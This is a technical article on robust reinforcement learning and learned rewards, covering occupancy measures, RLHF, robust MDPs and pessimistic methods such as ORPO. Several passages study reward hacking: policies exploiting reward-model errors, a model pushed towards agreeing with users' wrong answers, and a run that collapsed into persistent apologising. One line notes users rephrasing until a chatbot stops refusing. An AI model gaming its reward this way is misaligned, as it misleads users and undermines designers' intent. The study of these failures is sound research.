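# Why robust reinforcement learning is difficult: distribution shift and worst-case guarantees with learned rewards

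## Policies, learned rewards and how conditions change after training

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns higher rewards. Engineers use the method to control robots, play games and train language models. Programs are trained under one set of conditions and used under another. A robot that learned to walk in a simulator has to cope with real floors, and a chatbot trained to score well on a model of human approval has to deal with real people. Robust reinforcement learning aims to produce behaviour that still works when the environment, the observations or the reward differ from those in training.

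How hard it is to make a policy robust depends on what changes after training. Much of the theory, which has grown since the mid-2000s, concerns environments that behave differently from the designer's model of them. A newer concern is learned rewards, which are models fitted to human judgements. A learned reward can be wrong in situations where nobody has checked it, and training tends to push the policy towards those situations.

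### States, actions and return

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. At each step, the system is in a state s, an action a is drawn from the policy, and the action yields a reward r(s, a). The system then moves to a new state with probabilities, called the dynamics, that depend only on s and a. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, in which the reward at step t has weight γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards matter less.

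There is a second way to compute the return, and most arguments about wrong rewards lean on it. Count how often the policy visits each state-action pair, again giving a visit at step t the weight γ^t:

μ(s, a) = Σ over t of γ^t · Pr(the pair at step t is (s, a))

This is the policy's occupancy measure. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives the link to return by swapping the order of a sum. Instead of adding up rewards step by step, one adds them up pair by pair, each multiplied by its discounted number of visits:

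return = Σ over (s, a) of μ(s, a) · r(s, a)

In a small example from the same lecture notes, a system starts in a neutral state, moves to a good state G or a bad state B, returns to the neutral state, and repeats this forever. The reward is 1 in G and 0 elsewhere. In the neutral state, action 1 leads to G with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p. Let q be the overall probability that the policy's choice leads to G. The system is then in G with probability q at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the occupancy of G is q(γ + γ³ + …) = qγ/(1 − γ²). With these rewards, the occupancy of G is also the return. At γ = 0.9 it is about 4.74q.

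Once the occupancy measure is fixed, return is linear in the reward, so an error in the reward of one state-action pair affects the return in proportion to how often the policy visits that pair. The dynamics determine which occupancy measures are possible. For every state, the discounted time spent there must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted inflow, which depends on the transition probabilities. Over several steps those probabilities multiply one another, and the return is generally no longer a convex function of them. Grand-Clément therefore does not use occupancy measures when the dynamics are uncertain, but does when the rewards are.

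### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The rules of a board game supply the reward, but nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Designers have some true reward in mind, the thing they want maximised, but it is usually impractical to measure on every output, so they train on a learned reward instead. For language models, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it in the terms above, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Many methods treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem, so the dynamics no longer matter and the occupancy measure is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt.

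The data are comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. In an example that Liu, Shi and Sun take from a public dataset, the question is who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers the second answer. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores by assuming

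Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(r̂(A) − r̂(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

and r̂ is the learned reward. A gap of 1 between two responses means that annotators pick the better one 73% of the time; a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting is ordinary maximum likelihood: choose the parameters of r̂ that make the recorded choices most probable. Engineers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons. If only that last layer could change, the procedure would be logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

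Comparisons determine only differences in reward. Adding 5 to every response's score changes none of the predicted choices, so a score of 0.8 means nothing by itself. This is mostly harmless. A bigger problem is that the comparisons cover only the kinds of response annotators saw, and anywhere else the learned reward is a neural network's extrapolation. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues showed one way this extrapolation can go wrong. Most earlier work had judged a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it. McKinney and colleagues instead used the finished reward to train a new, randomly initialised policy, in small tabular worlds and continuous control tasks, and found that this retraining could fail.

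### Optimising with a KL penalty

With a learned reward in hand, designers train the policy to score well on it, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, the model as it was before this stage. The objective is

maximise (average of r̂ under π) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of log(π/π₀). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the cheaper it becomes to leave the reference policy. (Many papers give the letter β to the weight of the penalty itself, which is the reciprocal.)

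This problem has an exact solution. The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β · r̂(y)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, include a short proof. Call the reweighted policy π′. Substituting its definition turns the objective into (1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π′). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π′.

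The formula implies that, for any two responses to a prompt, training multiplies their odds by exp(β × the gap in learned reward). Only the gap matters, so the arbitrary constant in the Bradley-Terry scores cancels. At β = 10, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. This reweighting is the optimum of the standard objective, but real training runs only approximate it, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that treating it as exact is an idealisation.

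### Three kinds of mismatch

Conditions can change after training in at least three ways, and a policy that is robust to one can still fail under another.

When the **dynamics change**, the environment responds to actions differently than the nominal model predicts. The nominal model is the designer's single best estimate of the environment. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty simulated tasks with such changes, such as a robot's torso length moving from 0.3 to 0.5, or a change in wind or friction. The example with states G and B shows that changed dynamics can greatly reduce the return even when the reward is correct. Suppose that p is 0.1 in training. The best policy always takes action 2, reaches G nine times in ten, and earns a return of 4.26. If p turns out to be 0.9, the same policy earns 0.47, while action 1 would have earned 4.26. The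 policy's regret, which is the best policy's return in the actual situation minus its own, is 3.79.

**Perturbed observations and hostile opponents.** A policy's input can differ from the true state because sensors are noisy or late, or because somebody is interfering. Gu and colleagues treat deliberate interference as a zero-sum game between the policy and an adversary, and in one of their tasks a second robot arm obstructs the first. An opponent can search for a policy's weaknesses, which noise would hit only by chance. For example, a chatbot user may try one phrasing after another until the model stops refusing.

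The learned reward can disagree with the true reward even when the environment behaves as it did in training and the observations are clean. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives a clear example.

In that 2026 paper, the reward model had learned during its own training to score responses too highly when they contained apologies. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to apologise persistently, and the run collapsed.

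In that case, the policy's own optimisation caused the shift, and nothing outside the training loop had changed. Annotators had compared outputs of an early policy, but training then moved the policy towards outputs that the learned reward favoured and on which nobody had checked it. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, call this reward shift and describe it as a feedback loop in which optimisation amplifies the reward model's errors. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point using the exponential reweighting. Designers fit the reward on the reference policy's outputs, but its accuracy matters on the reweighted distribution of those outputs.

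Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers unlimited comparisons drawn from the starting policy. The reward model then converges to its best possible approximation of human judgement on that policy's outputs. After the first update, the policy produces a different mix of outputs, which different reward model parameters would generally fit better. The training signal is therefore slightly wrong from then on, and training may never reach the best policy. The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly, which seems safe.

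*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "distribution shift" for cases where some mechanism changes, whether the starting states, the observations, the execution of the policy, the transitions or the reward. It excludes mismatches that come from ordinary policy optimisation. Work on learned rewards uses the term more broadly, for any difference between the situations seen in training and those the trained policy meets or brings about. The narrower usage preserves a practical distinction, because a designer can decide how far to optimise but cannot prevent outside changes, such as a change in the wind.

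Experiments give little support to the idea that robustness is one general property. Wibowo and colleagues changed one component at a time in small grid worlds and found that the ranking of three standard algorithms depended on which component they changed. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 17 robust methods across 273 perturbation settings. The robust methods beat standard ones on average, but both performed much worse as the shifts grew. The kind of shift a method was designed for also did not reliably predict where it did well.

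### Average case and worst case

One way to prepare a policy for conditions that may differ after training is to maximise its average return over a range of conditions. Domain randomisation does this by drawing new physical parameters in the simulator for every training episode. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this method to vibrations in a vehicle's powertrain, and notes that a wider range of parameters makes learning harder and may make the policy more conservative.

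The other option is to fix an uncertainty set, a collection of environments or reward functions that the policy must withstand, and to maximise the worst-case return, the lowest return over all members of the set. For dynamics, the problem is

maximise over π the minimum, over P in the set, of the return of π under P

and for some sets a robust version of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for computing optimal policies, solves it.

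The two aims can lead to different policies even in the example with G and B. Suppose p is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and 0.9 with probability 0.1, and the policy depends only on the current state, so it cannot infer p from experience. The average-case policy always takes action 2. Its average return is 3.88, but its return is only 0.47 when p is 0.9. The worst-case policy chooses each action with probability 0.5, so it reaches G half the time and has a return of 2.37 whatever p is. Its return is about 1.5 lower on average but about 1.9 higher in the unlikely case. Which policy is better depends on how far one trusts the probabilities and how bad a return of 0.47 would be.

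Maximising average return does little to address uncertainty about the reward, because return is linear in the reward and the average return over several candidate rewards therefore equals the return under their average. A designer who trains five reward models and maximises their mean score is training on a single reward, and disagreement among the five does not affect the result. Accounting for that disagreement requires a different objective, such as a pessimistic one that scores each option by a low plausible value of its reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) optimises for the worst case over an uncertainty set containing every reward function that has a given correlation with the learned one on the reference policy's behaviour. The correlation does not constrain rewards for state-action pairs that the reference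 policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

### From reward error to return error

A basic inequality makes the role of the data precise. It concerns uncertainty about the reward, with the dynamics held fixed. Multiply each occupancy measure by 1 − γ, so that it sums to one, and measure returns on the same scale. Write μ for the occupancy measure of the policy under study and μ₀ for that of the data. By the identity for return,

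estimated return − true return = Σ μ · (r̂ − r) = Σ μ₀ · (μ/μ₀) · (r̂ − r)

The second step, a change of measure, is one that Liu, Sun and Zheng also use. Replacing the ratio μ/μ₀ by its largest value gives the bound:

|estimated return − true return| ≤ (largest μ/μ₀) × (mean absolute reward error on the data)

The first factor is the coverage ratio, which is how often the policy does something divided by how often it occurs in the data. If the ratio is five hundred, an error there can count five hundredfold. If the policy does something that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

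The largest ratio is a strict measure because one odd output can determine it. Tang and colleagues prove a bound that uses averages instead. The error is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root mean squared reward error on the data, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, or the average squared ratio over the data, minus one. They also show that, for a language model, the multiplier √(1 + χ²) is at most the product of a term for the mismatch in prompts and a term for the mismatch in responses.

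Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that no algorithm can, in general, escape the dependence on coverage. Let ε² be the mean squared reward error under the reference policy, and let C be an upper limit, of at least 16, on the average squared ratio between a good comparison policy and the reference policy. For any algorithm that works from the reference policy and the learned reward, there is a case within these limits in which it falls short of the comparison policy by at least ¼ · √(C · ε²). A particular reward model may do much better than this worst case, but its error on the data is not enough to show that it will.

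### A rare error

A toy case, which adds numbers to a stylised model by Dandapanthula and colleagues, shows how small the error on the data can be. Under the reference policy, bad outputs have probability 0.001 and all other outputs are good. Good outputs score 0 under both the true reward and the learned reward. Bad outputs score −1 under the true reward but +1 under the learned reward.

The learned reward looks excellent by the usual measures. Its mean squared error under the reference policy is 0.001 × 2² = 0.004, and a reviewer who reads a thousand random outputs has a 37% chance of seeing no bad ones. Exponential reweighting leaves the weight of good outputs at 0.999 but changes the weight of bad outputs from 0.001 to 0.001 × exp(β).

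| β | Share of bad outputs | Average learned reward | Average true reward | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001 | −0.001 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.003 | −0.003 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 13% | 0.13 | −0.13 | 129 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.52 | −0.52 | 523 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.96 | −0.96 | 957 |

At β = 10 the optimised policy produces bad outputs about 96% of the time. The learned reward rises all the way down the table while the true reward falls. This is an extreme case of overoptimisation, and researchers have measured milder versions in real language models. All of the error occurs where the ratio is largest, and the coverage bound holds with equality. The mean absolute error is 0.002 and the largest ratio is 957, and their product, 1.91, equals the gap between the learned and true averages.

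The KL penalty was active throughout. At β = 10, the optimised policy has a KL divergence of 6.4 from the reference policy. This subtracts 0.64 from the objective, less than the 0.96 gained in learned reward. The chi-squared divergence between the same two policies is about 914. If the bad outputs had been ten times rarer under the reference policy but just as common after optimisation, the KL divergence would have been only about 2.2 higher, while the chi-squared divergence would have been ten times as large.

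The example assumes that no good output scores as well as the bad ones. If half of the ordinary outputs truly earned +1, training would shift weight to them as well, and the share of bad outputs would settle near 0.2% however large β became. A rare error does this much damage only when its score is at the very top of the learned reward's range.

Such errors do occur. Dandapanthula and colleagues had a language model answer trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer, and let it choose only between the correct answer and the user's. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time. They then prompted the same model to score the answers, rewarding agreement with the user, and computed the exact reweighted policy at β = 4. That policy was wrong 37.7% of the time.

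## The case for optimising against the worst case in a set

A designer who does not know which environment a policy will run in may still be able to list the plausible ones. In robust optimisation, this list is the uncertainty set, and the designer picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across it. If that return is 8, the policy's expected return is at least 8 in every environment in the set. The designer does not need to know how likely each environment is, and the guarantee holds whether the environment is chosen at random or by an opponent.

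*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) gives the example of a controller that stabilises aircraft of different shapes and masses in different weather. Good average performance over those configurations is of little use if the controller fails in one of them.

### From robust control to robust Markov decision processes

The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. In traditional robust control, engineers look for controllers that keep a system stable even when their model of it is somewhat wrong, without reference to any reward. Economists have used related methods. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) consider a decision maker who has an approximate model and fears that it is wrong, but only within a limit on relative entropy (KL divergence). They connect the problem to two-player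 zero-sum games and to a 1989 theory by Gilboa and Schmeidler, in which people judge an option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions.

Satia and Lave studied Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities as early as 1973. Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) developed the modern framework at about the same time. Both papers address the practical problem that a policy that is optimal for transition probabilities estimated from data can be very sensitive to errors in those estimates.

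Iyengar describes the robust problem as a game. The decision maker chooses a policy, and an imaginary adversary who sees that policy chooses the dynamics in the set that give it the lowest return. The reward is known, and only the dynamics are uncertain.

### Rectangular sets

The adversary's power depends on whether its choice in one place restricts its choices elsewhere. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for each state, so that any permitted behaviour of one state can go with any permitted behaviour of another. It is sa-rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair. In symbols, the set is a product of smaller sets:

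s-rectangular: 𝒫 = product over s of 𝒫(s)

sa-rectangular: 𝒫 = product over (s, a) of 𝒫(s, a)

The set 𝒫(s) contains the possible transition probabilities for all actions in state s taken together, and 𝒫(s, a) contains those for a single action a. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

The example with the good state G and the bad state B shows how much the difference can matter. Action 1 leads to G with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The set is s-rectangular because only the neutral state has uncertain transitions, but it is not sa-rectangular because both actions' probabilities depend on p. As before, mixing the two actions equally guarantees a return of 2.37. If each action instead has its own probability of reaching G, again anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the adversary sets both to 0.1, and no policy can guarantee more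 than 0.47. This larger set includes environments in which both actions are bad, even if the designer knows that one of them must be good.

Many real uncertainties fit neither definition. A robot's mass affects its motion in every state, so the adversary should not be able to choose a heavy robot in one state and a light one in the next. The designer can enlarge the set until it is rectangular, and a guarantee over the larger set still covers the original one, but the guaranteed return may be much lower. Iyengar acknowledges that rectangularity is not always appropriate. The reason to accept it is that, without it, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

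### The robust Bellman equation

Let v(s) be the highest return that the decision maker can guarantee from state s. For an sa-rectangular set, it satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ over s′ of p(s′) · v(s′) ]

The ordinary Bellman equation has the same form, with the nominal probabilities in place of the minimum.

Iyengar proves the robust version for a finite number of steps by working backwards. At each step, the adversary chooses the current and later transition probabilities. Under rectangularity, the current choice does not restrict the later ones, so the adversary can settle those first, separately for each next state. The immediate reward does not depend on the later choices, so the adversary then makes its current choice to minimise the average of the immediate reward plus the worst-case value of the next state. The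 decision maker can also pick the best continuation separately for each next state, which leaves a one-step game. Randomising between actions does not help in this game, because the adversary minimises the value of each action separately. The value of a mixture is therefore an average of those minima, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

With an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses jointly for all the actions in a state, and making one action worse may make another better. The maximum is then over action probabilities, and the best policy may have to randomise, as it does with G and B.

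The best guarantee also depends on the shape of the set. Grand-Clément considers a version in which p is either exactly 0 or exactly 1. A policy with memory can try an action at random, observe the result, and then repeat the action or switch for good. At γ = 0.9 this guarantees 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy that looks only at the current state. If p can also take every value in between, the advantage disappears, because at p = 0.5 both actions are equally good and there is nothing to learn. In general, policies without memory are enough when an s-rectangular set is closed and convex.

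Robust value iteration starts with any guess for v, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation for every state, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. Their averages under any p also differ by at most d, and so do the minima and maxima of those averages. Multiplying by the discount factor reduces this bound to γd. After t rounds the error is therefore at most γ^t times the initial error. With γ = 0.9, the error falls by a factor of at least 100 in 44 rounds. The policy then takes the action that attains the maximum in each state.

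### One step with numbers

Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and a state worth 0 with probability 0.1, while a safe action is always worth 8.5. Under the nominal model the risky action is worth 9, so an ordinary policy takes it. If the adversary may shift up to 0.1 of probability between the two outcomes, it shifts the full 0.1 from the good outcome to the bad one. The risky action is then worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robust policy takes the safe action.

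The choice of policy changes once the adversary can shift the probability by more than 0.05. The robust policy's expected return is 0.5 lower than the nominal policy's if the nominal model is exactly right, and 0.5 higher if the true probability is 0.8.

When the set limits the total probability moved, the worst-case average is the nominal average minus a penalty. The penalty is the amount moved times the gap between the best and worst next states, here 0.1 × 10 = 1. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) uses formulas of this kind, which replace the adversary with a penalty term, for several ways of measuring the change. The formulas can be too pessimistic because they ignore that probabilities cannot be negative. If the good outcome had a nominal probability of only 0.05, the adversary could not take 0.1 away from it.

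### The KL dual

Many designers measure the change in the dynamics by KL divergence instead. Let q be the nominal probabilities of the next states for one state-action pair, and let the adversary pick any p with KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ρ. Convex duality reduces the adversary's minimisation over p to a search over one number, even with a million possible next states.

The trick is to replace the limit on divergence by a price λ > 0 and solve

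minimise over p: Σ p(s′) · v(s′) + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

This has the same form as the KL-penalised objective from language model training, with the nominal model q in place of the reference policy, −v in place of the learned reward, and λ as the weight of the KL penalty. The solution again reweights exponentially, this time towards low-value states, with p(s′) proportional to q(s′) · exp(−v(s′)/λ). The minimum is −λ · log Z, where Z = Σ q(s′) · exp(−v(s′)/λ).

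Any p within the limit pays at most λρ for its divergence, so its average value is at least −λ · log Z − λρ. Every λ therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, and the best of these bounds is exact:

min over p of Σ p(s′) · v(s′) = max over λ > 0 of [ −λ · log Σ q(s′) · exp(−v(s′)/λ) − λρ ]

In the example above, moving 0.1 of probability to the bad outcome produces a KL divergence of 0.044. With ρ = 0.044, the bound is 7.31 at λ = 5 and 7.50 at λ = 30. It peaks at 8.00 near λ = 12.3, which matches the direct calculation.

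The expression in brackets has a single peak, so repeatedly halving the search interval finds it quickly. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, an earlier and shorter version of their work, Nilim and El Ghaoui show that the search time grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. They conclude that robustness takes almost no more computation than the ordinary Bellman recursion.

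The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters. KL(p ‖ q) is infinite if p gives any probability to an outcome that q rules out, so the adversary can never produce an event that is missing from the nominal model. Nilim and El Ghaoui also consider sets that contain every p under which the observed data would be reasonably likely. These sets limit the divergence in the opposite order, so they allow outcomes absent from the data.

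### Approximations in deep reinforcement learning

Robust value iteration needs a table of states, which a robot with continuous joint angles does not have. Deep reinforcement learning represents policies and values with neural networks, so it can only approximate robust value iteration.

One approach is to train an adversary alongside the policy. In Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL), the adversary applies forces to a simulated robot while the policy learns to do its task despite them. In M2TD3, a later method, the adversary chooses physical parameters such as mass and friction. Zouitine and colleagues warn that such training can get stuck at a point where neither the policy nor the adversary can improve through small changes, even though the policy is not the robust one.

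Their own method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), trains only one player at a time. It relies on the fact that, for rectangular sets under the conditions above, the order of play does not matter. The highest return that a policy can guarantee equals the best achievable return in the least favourable environment. The method therefore looks for that environment:

1. Train an ordinary policy in one environment and keep its estimates of how good each action is in each state.
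2. Score each action by the lowest of the estimates collected so far, and let the current policy take the action with the highest score.
3. Search the uncertainty set for the environment in which this policy does worst.
4. Stop if its return there matches the score it predicted. Otherwise train a new ordinary policy in that environment, add its estimates to the collection and go back to step 2.

Zouitine and colleagues tested a deep version of IWOCS on eleven combinations of a simulated robot and an uncertainty set, each with two or three uncertain physical parameters. They scaled the worst-case scores so that a standard method trained only in the default environment scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. IWOCS averaged 1.88, domain randomisation 0.70 and RARL about 0. IWOCS beat M2TD3 on six of the eleven tasks. Much of its average lead comes from two tasks with a hopping robot, and it averaged 1.08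 over the other nine.

The exact theory's guarantee does not apply to these scores. The uncertainty sets in the experiments are not rectangular, and a search that misses the worst environment will overstate the worst-case return. In four of ten runs on one humanoid task, IWOCS stopped after a single round, while other runs settled on different worst-case environments.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus is a coefficient times the entropy of the policy's choice of action, which is the average of −log π(a). Eysenbach and Levine prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this can maximise a lower bound on a worst-case return, even though the method has no explicit adversary.

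Their proof begins with uncertainty about the reward, and a one-step problem is enough to show the idea. Let the coefficient be 1, and let the adversary replace the reward r by any r̃ that satisfies

log Σ over a of exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε

The adversary can then cut the reward of one action a lot or of several actions a little. The lowest average reward it can force is

(average of r under π) + (entropy of π) − ε

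Since ε is fixed, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy also has the highest worst-case reward. If a policy always takes the same action, the adversary can concentrate its reward cuts on that action, but a more random policy forces it to spread them across several.

Eysenbach and Levine then extend the argument to the dynamics. The return under changed dynamics p̃ equals a return under the original dynamics p in which each trajectory has a weight, the product of the ratios p̃/p along it. Taking logarithms turns the weights into additions to the reward, which the first part of the proof can handle. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the result is a lower bound. For positive rewards and episodes of T steps, it is

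worst-case return ≥ T · exp(maximum-entropy objective under p with reward r̄)

where r̄(s, a) = (1/T) · log r(s, a) + (entropy of the next state given s and a)

The bound applies to the return measured with r, but training has to use the more pessimistic reward r̄. Computing r̄ generally requires knowing how random the dynamics are in each state. Running a standard maximum-entropy algorithm on r does not give this guarantee for r. Eysenbach and Levine note that their set of environments differs from the usual KL sets, and that useful robustness requires a fairly large entropy coefficient. A policy that maximises a lower bound may not have the highest worst-case return.

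Their experiments suggest that the effect is real but limited. In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a hole, they searched for the displacement of the hole that most reduced each policy's performance. The maximum-entropy policy still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 cm, while the standard policy failed, and both failed at larger displacements.

### What the guarantee presupposes

The guarantee holds only if the real environment is in the uncertainty set. In that case, the policy's real return is at least its worst-case return, because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value of any member. If the real environment is outside the set, the policy may still do well, but the theorem gives no lower bound on its return.

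A designer who estimates the dynamics from data can attach a probability to this condition. Iyengar builds uncertainty sets from statistical confidence regions. An exercise in Grand-Clément's notes shows that the policy then achieves its guaranteed return with at least the probability that the set contains the real dynamics. But the set has to contain the real dynamics for every state-action pair at once. If a designer draws a separate 95% region for each of 1,000 pairs, about 50 regions will fail to do so on average.

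A confidence region also covers only sampling error. It assumes the data come from the environment where the policy will act. More data from a simulator will shrink the region around the simulator's dynamics, and the real robot's dynamics may well be outside it.

Nilim and El Ghaoui prove that, in discounted problems with no final step, an adversary that can change the transition probabilities at every step can do no more damage than one that must fix them at the start. A policy that is robust to a fixed but unknown environment in such a set is therefore also robust to one that drifts within it.

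Finally, the guarantee applies only to the reward the designer specified. A policy can be robust to every plausible change in the dynamics and still pursue the wrong thing. The policy that learned to apologise persistently did this even though its environment had not changed. The same method works in principle with an uncertainty set of reward functions, but the guarantee then holds only if the set contains the true reward, and the designer has to decide which rewards are plausible for outputs that nobody has judged.

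## The case for staying close to the data behind the reward

Defining an uncertainty set of reward functions requires a rule for which rewards count as plausible, and pessimists base that rule on the data. They argue that a learned reward is reasonably reliable only for the kinds of output that annotators compared, so training should penalise a policy for moving away from those outputs. Only the reward is uncertain here, and the dynamics stay the same after training.

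Even if a learned reward's errors on unfamiliar outputs average zero, training moves the policy towards high-scoring outputs, which are more likely to be overrated. The policy's outputs will therefore usually be worse than their scores suggest. Pessimists assume that an unfamiliar output is worth less than its score, and they accept that the policy will miss some outputs that are both new and good.

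### Correlation on familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this view into a definition. They use "proxy reward" for any reward that stands in for the true one, whether a fitted model or a designer's formula. In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars help regulate human traffic, and the true reward is the negative of total commute time. Average speed looks like a good proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary human driving. But a policy trained to maximise average speed blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves fast while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

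A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true return than the reference policy. Some earlier work on robustness assumed that the proxy is within a fixed distance of the true reward everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues reject that assumption because in realistic cases, such as the blocked ramps, the proxy and the true reward can be arbitrarily far apart in a few places.

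A small example shows how much a correlation leaves open. A reference policy produces outcomes A, B and C equally often, and the designer knows that the learned reward has a correlation of 0.5 with the true one. Apart from changes of scale and starting point, only two rewards fit:

| Outcome | Learned reward | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −1 |

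The reference policy has an average reward of 0 under both candidates. A policy that maximises the learned reward always produces A, which earns 1 under candidate 1 but 0 under candidate 2. The pessimistic policy produces A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, which earns 1/3 under either candidate, and no policy can guarantee more. It still produces B sometimes, even though A scores higher under the learned reward, because B may be the best outcome.

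### ORPO

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true return of any policy that visits only state-action pairs the reference policy also visits. It is simplest with each reward in standard deviations from its mean under the reference policy. A policy's average true reward is then its improvement over the reference policy. Let r̂ and r be the learned and true rewards on this scale, and c their correlation, since r already has a meaning. Let E_π be an average over the policy's visits, E₀ an average over the reference policy's visits, and χ² the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Then

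E_π[r] ≥ (1/c) · ( E_π[r̂] − √(1 − c²) · √χ² )

The proof uses the difference r̂ − c·r, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c² under the reference policy. Let w = μ/μ₀ be the ratio of the two policies' visit frequencies. By a change of measure, the average difference under the new policy is E₀[(w − 1) · (r̂ − c·r)]. The average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy is χ², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average difference is at most √χ² · √(1 − c²). Rearranging gives the bound.

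Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) trains the policy to maximise the learned return minus a penalty for distribution shift. The penalty is larger when the correlation between the learned and true rewards is weaker.

The penalty applies to occupancy measures because small changes in actions can add up. A policy that gives a simulated diabetes patient slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose drifts to levels that the reference policy rarely produces. For a language model that answers single prompts, penalizing occupancy measures is the same as penalizing action probabilities.

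Occupancy measures are too large to tabulate in most environments, so ORPO trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the current policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. The log-odds it assigns to a pair estimate log w.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in the traffic and glucose simulations, a pandemic simulation, a small grid world and a language model. In all five, training on the proxy alone gave a lower true return than the reference policy, while training with the chi-squared penalty gave a higher one. In the glucose simulation, the reference policy scored −72,600, unpenalised training −599,000 and ORPO −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. A penalty on action probabilities gave no clear improvement in the glucose or pandemic simulations. These scores use the penalty strength that worked best for each method, as judged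 by the true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

The bound can also be too weak to justify any change. Suppose C is unavoidable a third of the time in the three-outcome example, so the policy can only replace B with A. If candidate 1 is the true reward, this raises both the learned and the true return, but the bound is negative for every such change and is −0.60 for a full switch to A. Laidlaw and colleagues use this construction, among others, to prove that such cases exist for every correlation between 0 and 1. Some caution is reasonable, since the switch does harm if candidate 2 is the true reward.

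### The worst reward for a fixed policy

ORPO maximises a lower bound on the true return. Liu and colleagues instead calculate the exact worst case over their set of correlated rewards. They use Lagrange multipliers, but a geometric argument close to one in their appendix gives the same result:

1. Fix the policy. The adversary picks a reward R with mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and with correlation c to r̂.
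2. Change the measure. Since R has mean 0 under the reference policy, the policy's return is E_π[R] = E₀[w · R] = E₀[(w − 1) · R].
3. Split the reward into R = c·r̂ + √(1 − c²) · u, where u has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with r̂. The adversary can choose only u.
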